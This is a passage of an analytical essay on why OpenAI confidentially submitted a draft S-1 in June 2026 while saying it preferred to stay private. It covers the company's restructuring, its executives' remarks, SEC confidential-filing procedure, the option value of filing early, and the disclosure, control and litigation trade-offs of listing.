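# Why OpenAI filed for an IPO while saying it would rather stay private

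## What OpenAI announced and what Altman said

OpenAI is the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT. On 8 June 2026 it announced that it had confidentially sent a draft of its listing papers to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the sale of shares to the public. In the same statement, it said a listing might be some way off because parts of its plans would probably be easier to carry out as a private company. Six months earlier, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had told a podcast that he was "0%" excited about running a public company. OpenAI was still private in early December 2026.

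A private company's shares do not trade on an exchange. They belong to its founders, its employees and investors who dealt with it directly, and the company can mostly keep its accounts to itself. When OpenAI made its announcement, it had not publicly disclosed how much money it made or when it planned to turn a profit, according to the Associated Press article *'We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it'* (2026). A public company has shares that anyone with a brokerage account can buy, and it must publish audited accounts and report its results on a fixed schedule. A private company usually goes public through an initial public offering, or IPO, in which it sells shares to the general public for the first time. An American company must first file a registration document called an S-1, which contains its audited accounts and a long description of the risks to investors. It may send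 the SEC a draft for review before making anything public, as OpenAI did.

A company's valuation is the price of one share multiplied by the number of shares. A public company's valuation changes with its share price every trading day, while a private company's is based on the most recent purchase of its shares, so it moves in jumps. OpenAI's jumps have been large. Investors in its 2024 funding round valued it at $157 billion, according to *Sam Altman sometimes wishes OpenAI were public* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025), and buyers of shares from current and former employees valued it at $500 billion in October 2025. By June 2026 its valuation was $852 billion.

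### A company under a nonprofit

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its stated mission is still to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that surpasses people at many tasks, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to pay for research on a larger scale. Investors in the subsidiary held a right to part of its profits instead of ordinary shares. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* explains that anything above 100 times the value of their original holding would have gone back to the nonprofit. An investment with those terms seems hard to sell to the general public.

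The restructuring of 28 October 2025 replaced OpenAI's capped-profit structure with ordinary stock. The subsidiary became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit was renamed the OpenAI Foundation. In announcing the deal, the board's chair wrote that the nonprofit remained in control (Taylor, 2025, *Built to benefit everyone*). The restructuring followed nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

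OpenAI's *Our structure* lists who owned the company at the closing. The Foundation held 26%, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft, the largest early corporate backer, held roughly 27%, which Fortune (2025) valued at around $135 billion. Current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The dollar amounts are those percentages of $500 billion. Any new shares OpenAI has sold since then will have reduced the percentages. The Foundation also received a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

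The Foundation owns about a quarter of the stock, but it appoints every member of the company's board and can replace directors at any time. If those rights survive a listing, people who buy OpenAI shares on an exchange will have very little say in who runs the company.

The deal also mattered for a listing because it lifted restrictions on raising capital that had bound OpenAI for years and ended Microsoft's exclusive right to supply its cloud computing. The new structure still faced a legal threat from Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, who had sued to remove Altman and undo the conversion to a for-profit business. In May 2026 a jury found that Musk had filed too late, and the judge dismissed the case. OpenAI announced the S-1 the following month.

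### The statement, clause by clause

OpenAI's *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026) consists of four sentences and a legal notice that the announcement is not an offer to sell anything. In the first sentence, OpenAI said it had "recently submitted a confidential S-1". It did not give the submission date, number of shares or price.

OpenAI then explained why it was making the filing public: "We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it." That is unusually blunt for a securities announcement, but the expectation was reasonable, because reporters had been getting details of OpenAI's listing plans since the previous October. It explains why OpenAI announced the filing but not why it filed, since a company that only wanted to avoid a leak could have chosen not to file.

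In the third sentence, OpenAI wrote, "We have not decided on timing yet", and added that the wait "may be a while". It did not say it was undecided about whether to list. The reason it gave for waiting was that there were "things we want to do that are likely easier as a private company". OpenAI was claiming only that some of its plans would likely be easier to carry out as a private company, not that a listing would make them impossible.

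OpenAI did not name the things that are easier to do as a private company. Altman published a separate text at about the same time with three goals: to build an automated AI researcher, to accelerate economic growth and to give everyone on Earth "a personal AGI". The filing announcement does not link these goals to staying private, and goals that broad do not obviously depend on whether a company's shares trade on an exchange.

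In the last sentence, OpenAI called the choice "a complicated set of tradeoffs" and said the filing gives it "the option to go public sooner if that ends up being best". "Sooner" implies a comparison with a later listing, and a company that intended to stay private for good would have little use for such an option. OpenAI did not promise to list, and options often lapse unused, but on 8 June it expressed a leaning towards going public later, with room to change its mind about how much later. "OpenAI would rather stay private" is therefore a fair summary only with "for now" added. OpenAI also did not say what "best" would mean, or for whom, which matters because its directors answer to a public purpose as well as to shareholders.

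### What Altman had been saying

On the day OpenAI completed its restructuring, Altman said on a livestream that an IPO was "the most likely path for us, given the capital needs that we'll have". Within two days, Reuters cited three people familiar with the matter as saying that OpenAI was preparing for a listing that could value it at up to $1 trillion (*Exclusive-OpenAI lays groundwork for juggernaut IPO at up to $1 trillion valuation*, 2025). In preliminary discussions it had looked at raising at least $60 billion, and it was considering filing as early as the second half of 2026. Sarah Friar, its chief financial officer, had told associates that the company aimed to list in 2027, though some advisers thought late 2026 was possible. A spokesperson replied that a listing was "not our focus" and that the company therefore could not have set a date. OpenAI submitted its draft filing slightly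 before the earliest date in the report.

Altman gave his own reply on BG2, a podcast co-hosted by Brad Gerstner, whose firm Altimeter Capital owns OpenAI shares. Gerstner had asked how a company with a reported $13 billion in revenue could make $1.4 trillion of commitments to computing infrastructure. Altman answered that revenue was well above $13 billion and offered to find Gerstner a buyer for his shares. He said there were "not many times" he wanted OpenAI to be public, but one attraction was that critics who predicted the company's collapse could short the stock. Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price, and lose money if the price rises. Altman said he "would love to see them get burned on that".

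This was more a joke at the critics' expense than an argument for listing. His comments on the Reuters story, which Quiroz-Gutierrez reported on 3 November 2025, are more useful. "I'm a realist," he said. "I assume it will happen someday." He added that there was no date in mind and no board decision, and that he did not know why people wrote such reports. These comments contradicted very little of the Reuters story, though they sounded like a denial. Reuters had described early groundwork and preliminary talks, and its sources had warned that the figures and timing could change. A company can also prepare for years before its board votes. Friar took the same public line that month, saying in remarks quoted by the newsletter Spyglass that an IPO was "not on the cards right now". The qualifier "right now" is consistent with what she had reportedly been telling associates about 2027.

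The "0%" remark came about six weeks later. Alex Kantrowitz, the journalist who hosts the Big Technology Podcast, interviewed Altman at OpenAI's headquarters on Tuesday 16 December 2025. He released the episode that Thursday with an accompanying page, *Sam Altman on OpenAI's Plan to Win, AI Personalization, Infrastructure Math* (Kantrowitz, 2025), whose full title ends with the words "The Inevitable IPO". Asked whether OpenAI would list in 2026, Altman replied "I don't know", according to Tangermann in *Sam Altman Unhappy With Fate He's Created for Himself*. Kantrowitz also asked whether he would take the company public before the need for funding forced him to. Benzinga's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Says '0%' Chance He's Excited* reproduces much of his answer, including the hesitations, and it is much more mixed than the "0%" remark.

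Altman began by saying that many factors were involved. He thought it "cool that public markets get to participate in value creation", presumably meaning that ordinary investors could share in the company's growth. He said OpenAI would in some sense be "very late to go public" compared with any earlier company. "It's wonderful to be a private company," he said, and immediately added, "We need lots of capital." He also expected OpenAI to "cross all of the sort of shareholder limits and stuff at some point". Under US law, a company with more than a certain number of registered shareholders has to report publicly much as a listed company does, even if it hasn't held an IPO, and so loses part of the advantage of staying private.

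Altman made headlines when he said of his own job, "Am I excited to be a public company CEO? 0%." He was in some ways excited for OpenAI to be public, but he also thought it would in some ways be "really annoying". He did not explain what would annoy him. Benzinga plausibly guessed earnings calls, regulatory filings and shareholder scrutiny.

So the "0%" is a poor guide to what OpenAI would do, because it reflects only how much Altman wanted the role. The need for capital and the shareholder limits would exist however he felt, and in October he had already cited the need for capital as the reason an IPO was likely. Kantrowitz drew a firmer conclusion in his write-up of the conversation, *I Spoke With Sam Altman*, where he translated the answer as "OpenAI is not going public in 2026". He turned out to be right about the date, although Altman had claimed not to know, and six months later the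 company gave itself the means to list that same year.

Fortune published the remark twice. Rogelberg (2025), *Sam Altman says he's '0%' excited to be CEO*, reported it on 19 December. On 19 June 2026, eleven days after the S-1 announcement, Fortune ran an updated version, Rogelberg (2026), *Sam Altman was '0%' excited to be a CEO*, with a headline that set the quotation against the filing. The updated article dates the podcast correctly and carries a note about the earlier version, but it leaves out the December article's mention that Altman did not know whether OpenAI would go public the next year. Readers who first saw the quotation that June could easily have taken a remark from half a year earlier for his comment on the filing.

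Friar had meanwhile become more open about wanting OpenAI to be able to list. "I want us to be ready," she told the Associated Press in April 2026. She said OpenAI was already "acting with the good hygiene of a public company", for instance by measuring revenue the way a listed company must. She called the public markets "much bigger than the private markets". ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026) includes a condition she attached in the same interview, "if you believe compute is a competitive advantage". Compute means the chips, data centers and electricity that AI models run on. She also counted outside scrutiny as a benefit, describing a "credentializing moment" when the SEC governs a company and people check its balance sheet.

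By June 2026, OpenAI's chief executive expected the company to go public but wasn't looking forward to it, and its finance chief wanted the company to be ready. Rivals were also moving toward listings. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, had disclosed its IPO plans a week before, and Musk's rocket company SpaceX was already pitching its shares to investors. These facts don't establish why OpenAI filed when it did, given that it saw advantages in waiting and had no date in mind, or why it then held off on going public.

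## How a confidential filing keeps the choice open

A company that sends the SEC a confidential draft has not yet offered shares to the public, and it can drop the plan without ever publishing its accounts. It can also complete the SEC's review, the slowest official part of a listing, before deciding whether to list. OpenAI could therefore file while leaning towards staying private for now. The arrangement may still have drawbacks, depending on what happens during the wait.

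### From the first draft to the first trade

Work on an IPO starts long before the SEC receives a filing. Auditors have to check the company's accounts, and lawyers, accountants and executives use them to write the S-1. The accounting firm Cherry Bekaert, in *IPO Meaning How It Works Why Companies Go Public*, says the process takes six months to more than a year from the decision to the first day of trading, and that some companies begin two years ahead. OpenAI's pace looks ordinary by that measure, since Reuters reported its early preparations in October 2025, a little over seven months before the announcement.

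The company then sends the draft through the SEC's electronic filing system, with a cover letter in which it promises to publish the draft in good time if the offering goes ahead. The draft should be substantially complete, according to the SEC's *Draft Registration Statement Processing Procedures Expanded* (2017), although the company may leave out financial information it reasonably believes the public version won't need.

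Large American companies have been able to file confidentially only since July 2017. A 2012 law, the JOBS Act, gave this option to "emerging growth companies", a category for smaller businesses that excludes OpenAI because its revenue is far too high. The SEC's staff then extended the option to all companies under a policy that the staff can limit or end. In March 2025 they widened the policy to let public companies use it however long ago they listed, and to let any company leave some details about its underwriters, the banks that sell the shares, out of the first draft (*Corp Fin Enhances Draft Registration Statement Accommodations*, 2025). The second change lets a company listing for the first time start the review before it has settled on its banks. The law firm Goodwin, in *SEC Staff Expands Draft Registration Statement Accommodations* (2025), describes the aim as more flexibility in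 planning and timing offerings. A further extension in September 2026 covered only asset-backed securities, which are bonds paid out of pools of loans (Dunshee, *Draft Registration Statements*, 2026).

After the company submits its draft, SEC staff read it and send comments. They may ask the company to explain an accounting choice, rewrite a passage or disclose more. The company answers each comment by letter and amends the draft, and the staff may then ask more questions. The SEC's *Filing Review Process* (2019) states that the staff do not judge whether the shares are a good investment.

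In March 2026, first comments took about 30 days on average (Dunshee 2026, *Corp Fin's Disclosure Review Program*). They had taken about 70 days the previous November, when the government reopened after a shutdown with more than 1,000 registration statements waiting. At the March pace, OpenAI would have received its first comments by early July. How long later rounds take depends mostly on how hard the questions are and how fast the company answers them.

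If the company decides to go ahead, it must publish the S-1 at least 15 days before the roadshow, the meetings in which its managers present the offering to investors. It must also publish the first confidential draft and every amendment, so readers can see what changed during the SEC's review. The roadshow usually lasts a week or two while the underwriters collect orders. The company then asks the SEC to declare the registration effective and agrees a price with the banks, and its shares normally start trading the next day. A company that has already answered the SEC's comments can therefore go from public filing to first trade in about a month. The SEC publishes its correspondence with the company no sooner than 20 business days after the registration takes effect, so investors in the IPO can't read it before they buy.

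The company can stop at any point before it sells the shares. Once it files publicly, its accounts are out, but if it stops before then, it can avoid disclosure altogether, as the law firm Linklaters notes in *SEC Expands Confidential Submission Options for Registration Statements*. Stopping early also saves most of the money. The underwriting fee is the largest direct cost, according to PwC's *Considering an IPO?*, and banks normally earn it only when they sell the shares. The SEC's fee is due at the public filing. A company that gives up at the confidential stage has mainly paid lawyers and accountants and used a good deal of its finance department's time.

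### Why OpenAI could say so little

OpenAI wrote that it had "submitted" an S-1. The SEC staff's question-and-answer page, *Voluntary Submission of Draft Registration Statements* (2024), explains that submitting a draft does not legally count as filing a registration statement. Executives don't have to sign the draft, and auditors don't have to consent to the use of their work in it. But submitting a draft does not lift the ban in Section 5(c) of the Securities Act of 1933, which forbids offers of shares before the company files a registration statement, with some exceptions.

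In securities law, even a press release that stirs up interest in the shares can count as an offer, and making an offer too early is known as gun-jumping. Rule 135 gives companies a safe way to announce a planned offering. Under the rule, published in eCFR's *Notice of proposed registered offerings*, the notice must state that it is not an offer and may otherwise include only the issuer's name, the type, amount and basic terms of the securities, any sales by existing holders, the expected timing, a brief account of how and why the company is making the offering, and whether it is limited to a particular class of buyers. The notice may not name the underwriters. Nor may the company use it to ask investors whether they would be interested, according to an SEC staff interpretation in PwC's *Section 513 Rule 135*.

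OpenAI cited Rule 135 in its legal notice, so it had evidently checked what the rule allows a company to say. The rule largely explains why the statement was a single paragraph with no figures. It also helps explain why OpenAI never named the "things we want to do", since business plans aren't among the permitted topics. A company may give the purpose of the offering, but these were reasons for delaying it, and a paragraph about exciting projects might have looked like early marketing.

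OpenAI's announcement did not keep strictly to the list of what Rule 135 permits. Its remark about leaks is not on the list, and its reason for waiting fits only if "anticipated timing" is read generously. OpenAI could probably have added a few words such as "raise private capital" or "restructure our research" at little extra risk. It could also have given no reason at all. And because Rule 135 applies to notices about an offering, Altman could presumably set out his three broad goals elsewhere. The rule therefore explains why the announcement was brief better than why it was vague. OpenAI may not have wanted competitors to see its specific plans, or may not have settled on them.

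The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, thinks the communication rules are too hard to follow. In a speech on 26 May 2026, quoted by Ervine (2026) in *Chairman Atkins Seeks Comments on IPO Modernization*, he called them a "spider web" and asked for proposals by 27 July. The rules were still under review on 1 July, when Dunshee (2026) surveyed the reforms, so OpenAI made its announcement under the old ones. The SEC had also proposed, a week before the speech, letting more companies use Form S-3, a shorter registration form, as Juarez, Pinedo and Hirshberg explain in *The SEC's Proposal on Registered Offering Reform*. The review and the proposal gave a company in no hurry some reason to hope that going public would get easier.

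Announcing the draft created a small risk that the SEC would have to release it. The SEC can withhold a large company's draft under the Freedom of Information Act's exemption for confidential commercial information, but its staff warn that a public statement about the offering may affect whether it can still do so.

### What the option is worth

A confidential filing works much like a financial option, which is a right, paid for up front, to buy or sell something later without any obligation to do so. The company spends a modest sum now. If a listing later becomes far more attractive than another private funding round, its shares can be trading within weeks, while an unprepared company would need six months or more. If that never happens, the company loses the modest sum. Filing early also deals with the stage the company controls least, since internal preparation would not have shortened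 the queue after the shutdown.

An invented example gives a sense of the sizes involved. Suppose that preparation costs $20 million, and that there is a 30% chance that listing soon becomes worth $5 billion more to the company than a private round. An unprepared company would miss half of those chances because the market would turn before it was ready. A prepared company would catch them all. On average, preparation then brings in

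0.30 × 0.50 × $5 billion = $750 million,

or $730 million after its cost. The table varies the inputs, all of them equally invented.

| Case | Chance that listing becomes attractive | Advantage over a private round | Share of chances an unprepared company misses | Average gain | After the $20 million cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 30% | $5 billion | 50% | $750 million | $730 million |
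| Attractive moments are rare | 5% | $5 billion | 50% | $125 million | $105 million |
| Private money is nearly as good | 30% | $100 million | 50% | $15 million | −$5 million |
| Good markets last | 30% | $5 billion | 1% | $15 million | −$5 million |
| Everything is less favorable | 5% | $1 billion | 20% | $10 million | −$10 million |

Only a large change to a single input would overturn the result. With the other inputs unchanged, preparation would remain worthwhile until the chance of an attractive moment to go public fell to 0.8%. The argument is weakest when private investors will pay almost as much as the public, or when the good market lasts long enough for an unprepared company to catch up.

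The example combines preparing a filing with submitting it, but a company can have its accounts audited and write a complete S-1 without sending it to anyone. Suppose that this preparation alone cuts the share of missed chances from 50% to 20%. Submitting the draft then accounts for only the last 20%, worth $300 million of the $750 million. That is still a large return for sending in a document the company has already written, but much of the value the example attributes to filing would come from preparation.

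### What companies wait for

Pástor and Veronesi (2005), in *Rational IPO Waves*, treat the whole decision to go public as an option. They wanted to explain why the number of listings varies so widely. In the United States, 845 companies went public in 1996 and only 87 in 2002. In their model, waves of IPOs occur even though every share sells at a fair price. Many researchers had argued instead that companies list when investors overvalue shares. Pástor and Veronesi objected that owners would then have to spot a mistake that investors missed.

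In the model an inventor patents an idea and starts a private firm, which earns nothing until an IPO pays for production. The inventor can list at any time before the patent expires. If M is the firm's market value at the IPO, f the fraction that goes to the underwriters and B the capital needed to start production, the inventor gains

M × (1 − f) − B.

If market conditions never changed, the inventor would go public immediately, because waiting would only use up the patent's remaining term. But M rises and falls with the market, so the inventor may do better by waiting for a better moment.

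A better moment to go public can come when the return investors expect from the stock market falls, because they then accept less reward for holding shares and pay more for the same future profits. It can also come when expected profits rise across the economy, or when it becomes less certain how profitable new firms will be. Uncertainty raises valuations because profits compound, so a firm that does much better than expected gains more value than an equally disappointing firm loses, and a wider spread of outcomes raises the average. Pástor and Veronesi expect this kind of uncertainty to be high during technological revolutions, and AI companies in 2026 seem to be an example.

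Listings cluster in the model because all the waiting firms watch the same market, and many go public at about the same time when conditions improve enough. Pástor and Veronesi's simulation adds one new idea per period, so bursts of invention cannot be causing the waves. In US data from 1960 to 2002, they found that listings increased after high market returns and that low returns tended to follow these increases. Listings tracked recent changes in share prices, but had no significant relation to the level of prices relative to companies' book value. That does not fit well with the theory that companies list when shares are overvalued, although Pástor and Veronesi accept that their results do not disprove it.

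Pástor and Veronesi's model fits OpenAI only in part. Its firms have no revenue and no private investors to turn to, and OpenAI had both. It also leaves out the owners' wish to keep control. In the model, the inventor uses up the option by filing, and the IPO follows after a fixed delay for the roadshow. *The waiting period of initial public offerings* separates the decision to file from the later decision on price and date, and treats Pástor and Veronesi's work as a theory of the decision to file. A confidential submission comes before both decisions. It leaves the option unused and shortens the delay between the decision to list and the sale, so market conditions have less time to change.

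Clustering could also affect the invented $5 billion. If good moments arrive for everyone at once, prepared companies will compete for the same investors, and the advantage of listing may be smaller than it would be for a company on its own. But a company that is ready and has published nothing can watch another go first. In Axios's *OpenAI files paperwork for an IPO*, Harrison Rolfes of the data firm PitchBook says OpenAI might be able to study Anthropic's disclosures and adjust its own.

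### What waiting costs

The accounts in a draft filing go out of date. A draft from around June 2026 would have relied on audited figures for 2025, perhaps with the first quarter of 2026 added. To list in the spring of 2027, the company would need audited figures for 2026, which means another audit, a rewritten description of the business and its risks, and probably more comments from the SEC. The SEC also expects timely replies to its comments, though its staff may grant extensions. These costs are small next to the sums in the example, but the company has to keep paying them, and its head start shrinks whenever the filing goes out of date.

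The effect on expectations is harder to measure. Employees whose wealth is mostly in shares may start counting on a date when they can sell, and investors may have paid a price based on a listing happening soon. Axios reported that OpenAI was also working on a tender offer, an organized sale in which existing holders of a private company can sell shares to approved buyers. That would relieve some of the pressure to go public if there were enough buyers.

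A company that keeps its draft secret can also abandon it without anyone noticing. OpenAI announced its filing and so gave up that protection, which it expected to lose anyway. It sensibly warned that the wait "may be a while", but Bloomberg reported, according to Axios, that the listing could come as soon as that fall. When the likely date moved to 2027, it looked like a postponement, even though OpenAI's June statement had set no deadline.

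In the invented example, a public delay could easily cost more than the preparation was worth. Suppose the company is worth $850 billion and has to raise $50 billion privately in the 70% of cases where listing never becomes attractive. If investors take the delay as a bad sign and value the company 3% lower, its existing owners lose nearly $1.5 billion, because they must give up more shares for the same money. Averaged over all cases, the loss is about $1 billion, compared with the $730 million the preparation was worth.

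## What is easier for a private company

At an event in Abu Dhabi in June 2023, three years before the filing, Altman gave a reason for staying private. He said that once OpenAI developed superintelligence, which usually means AI far more capable than any person, it would probably make "some decisions that public market investors would view very strangely". *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public now* (Shin, 2023) reports that he saw a real chance of having to make "a very strange decision" someday and did not want Wall Street to sue him over it. He gave no example, but a company that had built superintelligence might decide to keep it off the market.

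At the time, OpenAI was valued at nearly $30 billion and capped its investors' profits, and Altman said he owned no shares because he wanted to be "non-conflicted". The cap is gone, so a decision that gives up profit could now cost investors far more. If anything, that makes the old worry more pressing, but OpenAI did not repeat it when it announced the filing.

On the day of the announcement, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a long essay about Altman's three goals, *Built for broad benefit* (2026). They compare AI to the arrival of electricity in rural America. They write that AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028, and that the company's main task is now to make advanced AI abundant and affordable. These plans would cost enormous sums, but the essay never mentions capital, investors or a listing.

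InvestmentNews' *OpenAI files IPO registration, but don’t expect market debut to be imminent* (2026) called the essay "implicitly, an investor pitch" and read the remark about private companies as a sign that OpenAI had not finished its conversion from nonprofit control. That reading looks weak, because OpenAI had completed the restructuring seven months earlier and Musk's challenge to it had already failed.

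Nobody outside OpenAI knows which plans it meant, but the most likely candidates are things a listing would make harder: keeping secrets, spending far ahead of revenue, keeping control of the board and avoiding lawsuits.

### Accounts, contracts and research

A listed American company must report its results every quarter and disclose certain major events within days. It must also file the contracts on which its business substantially depends, although it may black out confidential terms that are immaterial to investors. A rule called Regulation FD bars it from giving important information to favored investors before the public gets it. A private company such as OpenAI can show its accounts to the investors in a funding round, under a confidentiality agreement, without publishing them.

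Financial secrecy matters most when OpenAI bargains for compute. A supplier that knows how much cash OpenAI has, and how much it has promised to others, can judge how badly it needs a deal. Anthropic gave up much of this secrecy in October 2026 when it published its S-1, which suppliers and rivals can now read. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that the filing lists $417 billion of future leases for compute and infrastructure. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a newsletter writer's close reading of the filing, puts the company's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, presumably because it counts more than leases. It also reports that Anthropic still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised.

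OpenAI has less left to keep secret than most private companies, because much of its financial information is already public. In 2025, reporters published its approximate revenue and the size of its computing commitments, and Microsoft, which is listed, has had to record its share of OpenAI's losses in its published accounts. Outsiders still lack the details that someone negotiating with OpenAI would most like to see, such as the profit on each product or the terms on which the company could leave a contract.

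Research is easier to protect in a private company, though no securities rule requires a listed company to publish its experiments. A listed company can usually keep quiet about them as long as its silence doesn't make its other statements misleading, but it does have to explain its strategy. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic told investors that its core plan was to have AI speed up the building of better AI, and that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to do this. OpenAI had already announced a similar aim, with a target date, while private. A listing would therefore do little to expose the direction of its research, but it would put more pressure on OpenAI to explain a failed or late model if that changed what investors could expect to earn.

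### Spending ahead of revenue

A public company can lose as much money as its investors will tolerate, but it has to report the losses every quarter, and its share price changes the same day. If the price falls, the company has to sell more shares to raise the same amount, and its employees' stock is worth less. At OpenAI, this pressure would most affect the decision whether to order data centers years before customers pay for them.

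People were already judging Anthropic by its quarterly results before its shares traded anywhere. Its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the previous quarter. Mowshowitz thought that growth was disappointing for Anthropic, and traders on prediction markets marked the company down by about 4%. The fall might have been larger if they hadn't already known that Anthropic was having difficulties.

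A private company can have a bad quarter without any visible change in its valuation. But investors in its next funding round will ask about that quarter, and they can offer a lower price or decline to invest. Because this freedom lasts only until the next round, it is much more useful to a company that seldom raises money than to one that raises it constantly.

The SEC may soon reduce the difference in reporting between public and private companies. On 5 May 2026 it proposed letting public companies report every six months instead of every quarter (SEC, 2026). The new half-yearly form would require the same types of disclosure as the quarterly one (Cohen, Downes and Schollmeyer, *SEC Proposes to Implement Optional Semiannual Reporting*, 2026). A company could choose the new schedule on its S-1 (Orrick, *SEC proposes elective semiannual reporting option for public companies*, 2026), so OpenAI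 might never have to file a quarterly report. It would still have to disclose major events promptly (Particle.news, *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting for Public Companies*).

The CFA Institute, which certifies investment analysts, and two bodies that represent or certify financial advisers warned that half-yearly reports would widen information gaps and raise costs (Almazora, *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt*, 2026). The rule was still a proposal on 24 November 2026, when a group of Wharton professors argued in *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (Knowledge at Wharton, 2026) that the SEC overstates the benefits and understates the harms. Even if the SEC adopts the rule, OpenAI's investors might insist on quarterly figures, especially if Anthropic provides them.

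The SEC also proposed in November to cut what companies must disclose about executives' pay, according to Law360's *SEC Finally Issues Proposal To Limit Exec Pay Disclosures*. Lighter rules probably won't decide whether a company like OpenAI goes public. Ewens and Xiao estimated what regulation costs public companies and modeled how many companies would have listed without it. Regulatory costs explained only about 7.3% of the long decline in American IPOs, according to Columbia Business School's description of the research, and removing every cost added since 2000 would not have reversed the trend. Compliance is also a smaller burden, relative to size, for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars than for the typical company in such a study.

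### Who controls the company

Shareholders of an ordinary listed company elect its directors, usually with one vote per share. An investor who dislikes the strategy can buy stock and campaign to replace the board. If OpenAI listed on those terms, directors who held back a profitable model could lose their seats. The OpenAI Foundation currently appoints all of the company's directors, and its Safety and Security Committee has veto power (Fortune, 2026).

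A company can keep that arrangement after it lists. Many sell the public one class of shares and give founders another with most of the votes. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) includes figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter on how common this has become. In 2025, 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States had more than one class, as did 41% of all IPOs, against about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Dual-class technology IPOs since 1980 beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while single-class ones trailed by 2.4 points. These returns suggest that buyers have had little reason to refuse dual-class shares. They don't prove that founder control raises returns, since founders can most easily demand such terms when investors are already competing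 for the shares.

Anthropic went further with a structure, described in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), in which an outside trust elects a majority of the board through a special class of stock. The trust's power has no expiry date. A company owned by the seven co-founders gets a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, which leaves the public's shares with at most 49.9%, however many Anthropic issues. Neither the trust's stock nor the founders' share gives any claim on profits. Lichtenberg adds that if most of the founders cannot agree, their share votes in proportion to the public's votes, and that the share disappears once their company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

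OpenAI could keep the Foundation's appointment rights in a similar way. One important difference is that Anthropic describes its trustees as financially disinterested, whereas the Foundation held about a quarter of OpenAI's stock at the restructuring. If OpenAI's shares traded publicly, the Foundation could see every day how much its caution was costing its charitable budget.

Because OpenAI is a public benefit corporation, its directors also have some legal protection when they make unprofitable choices. They may consider the interests of people affected by the company's conduct as well as its mission (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). Axios warned in *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) that this status could lead some investors to pay less for Anthropic's stock, and considered the status a bigger issue than OpenAI's nonprofit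 foundation. But OpenAI has the same legal form, so it would face the same risk.

Employees and investors have overruled OpenAI's board even though the company is private. In November 2023 the nonprofit's directors dismissed Altman, then reinstated him within days after most of the staff threatened to leave and investors pressed for his return. According to a paper described in Fortune, the directors put investors at risk and also damaged the mission they were supposed to protect, because Altman stayed while the safety-minded board members left. Formal control seems the weakest reason for staying private, because OpenAI could write most of that control into the terms of a listing.

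### Lawsuits and short sellers

Altman's fear of lawsuits has a firmer basis. When a listed company's shares fall on bad news, lawyers often sue on behalf of everyone who bought while the company's earlier statements kept the price too high. Each buyer may have lost little, but the combined claim can run to billions of dollars. Buyers of private shares can also sue for fraud, but there are fewer of them, most negotiated their own terms, and they have no daily share price to show how much a misleading statement cost them.

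Shareholders might challenge a "very strange decision" even if it involved no misleading statement, by complaining that the directors gave too much weight to the mission and too little to profit. OpenAI is a Delaware company, and under Delaware law shareholders who bring such a case against an unlisted public benefit corporation must together own at least 2% of its shares, which is about $17 billion of stock at OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion. Once the company lists, shares worth $2 million are enough. A few wealthy individuals could then bring a case that only the largest investors can bring today. They would probably lose, since the law protects directors who are informed, have no personal interest in the outcome and make a choice that a person of sound judgment could approve. But even a losing case can take years and force a company to hand over internal documents.

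In September 2025 the SEC gave companies a possible defense against shareholder lawsuits. It announced that it would no longer hold up an IPO because a company required its shareholders to take disputes to arbitration, a private process without a jury. SpaceX, which listed in June 2026, was the first major company to use this policy, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026). SpaceX's bylaws send most disputes to a Texas business court, or to arbitration where that court has no jurisdiction. They also ban class actions in every forum, and this ban may matter more than the arbitration clause if judges uphold it.

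The arbitration fallback also covers claims under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, the main law against fraud in share trading. Only federal courts may hear these claims, so the Texas court has to turn them away, which sends them to arbitration, as Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* explains. SpaceX also bars anyone who owns less than 3% of its shares from suing directors on the company's behalf, according to a 2026 Fortune article on its shareholders. At its IPO valuation of $1.77 trillion, 3% was worth about $53 billion. New York's state and city comptrollers and California's largest public pension fund had objected to the plan in a letter in May. The Texas Lawbook lists their complaints, which also covered Musk's permanent extra votes and the limits on removing him.

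OpenAI could not easily copy this. Delaware responded to the SEC's change by prohibiting its companies from forcing disputes over their internal affairs into arbitration. A court might decide that federal arbitration law overrides the prohibition, but none had settled the question when SpaceX listed. OpenAI could reincorporate in Texas, as SpaceX did in 2024, but that would probably mean new talks with Delaware's attorney general.

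Avoiding short sellers is a smaller advantage of staying private. Private shares are hard to borrow, so critics cannot easily bet on a fall in OpenAI's value. If OpenAI were listed, they could try, and could profit from publishing any damaging information they found. They already have indirect ways to bet against OpenAI, such as shorting listed companies that depend on its orders.

### What happened to companies that listed

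Research on other companies offers a partial test of OpenAI's claim. In *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, Bernstein (2015) studied whether companies become less inventive after an IPO. Comparing a company before and after it lists can mislead, because if companies tend to list after a breakthrough, their later work will look worse even if listing did no harm. Bernstein therefore compared companies that completed an IPO with companies that filed for one but withdrew and stayed private. All were technology companies that completed or withdrew their IPOs between 1985 and 2003 (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2013).

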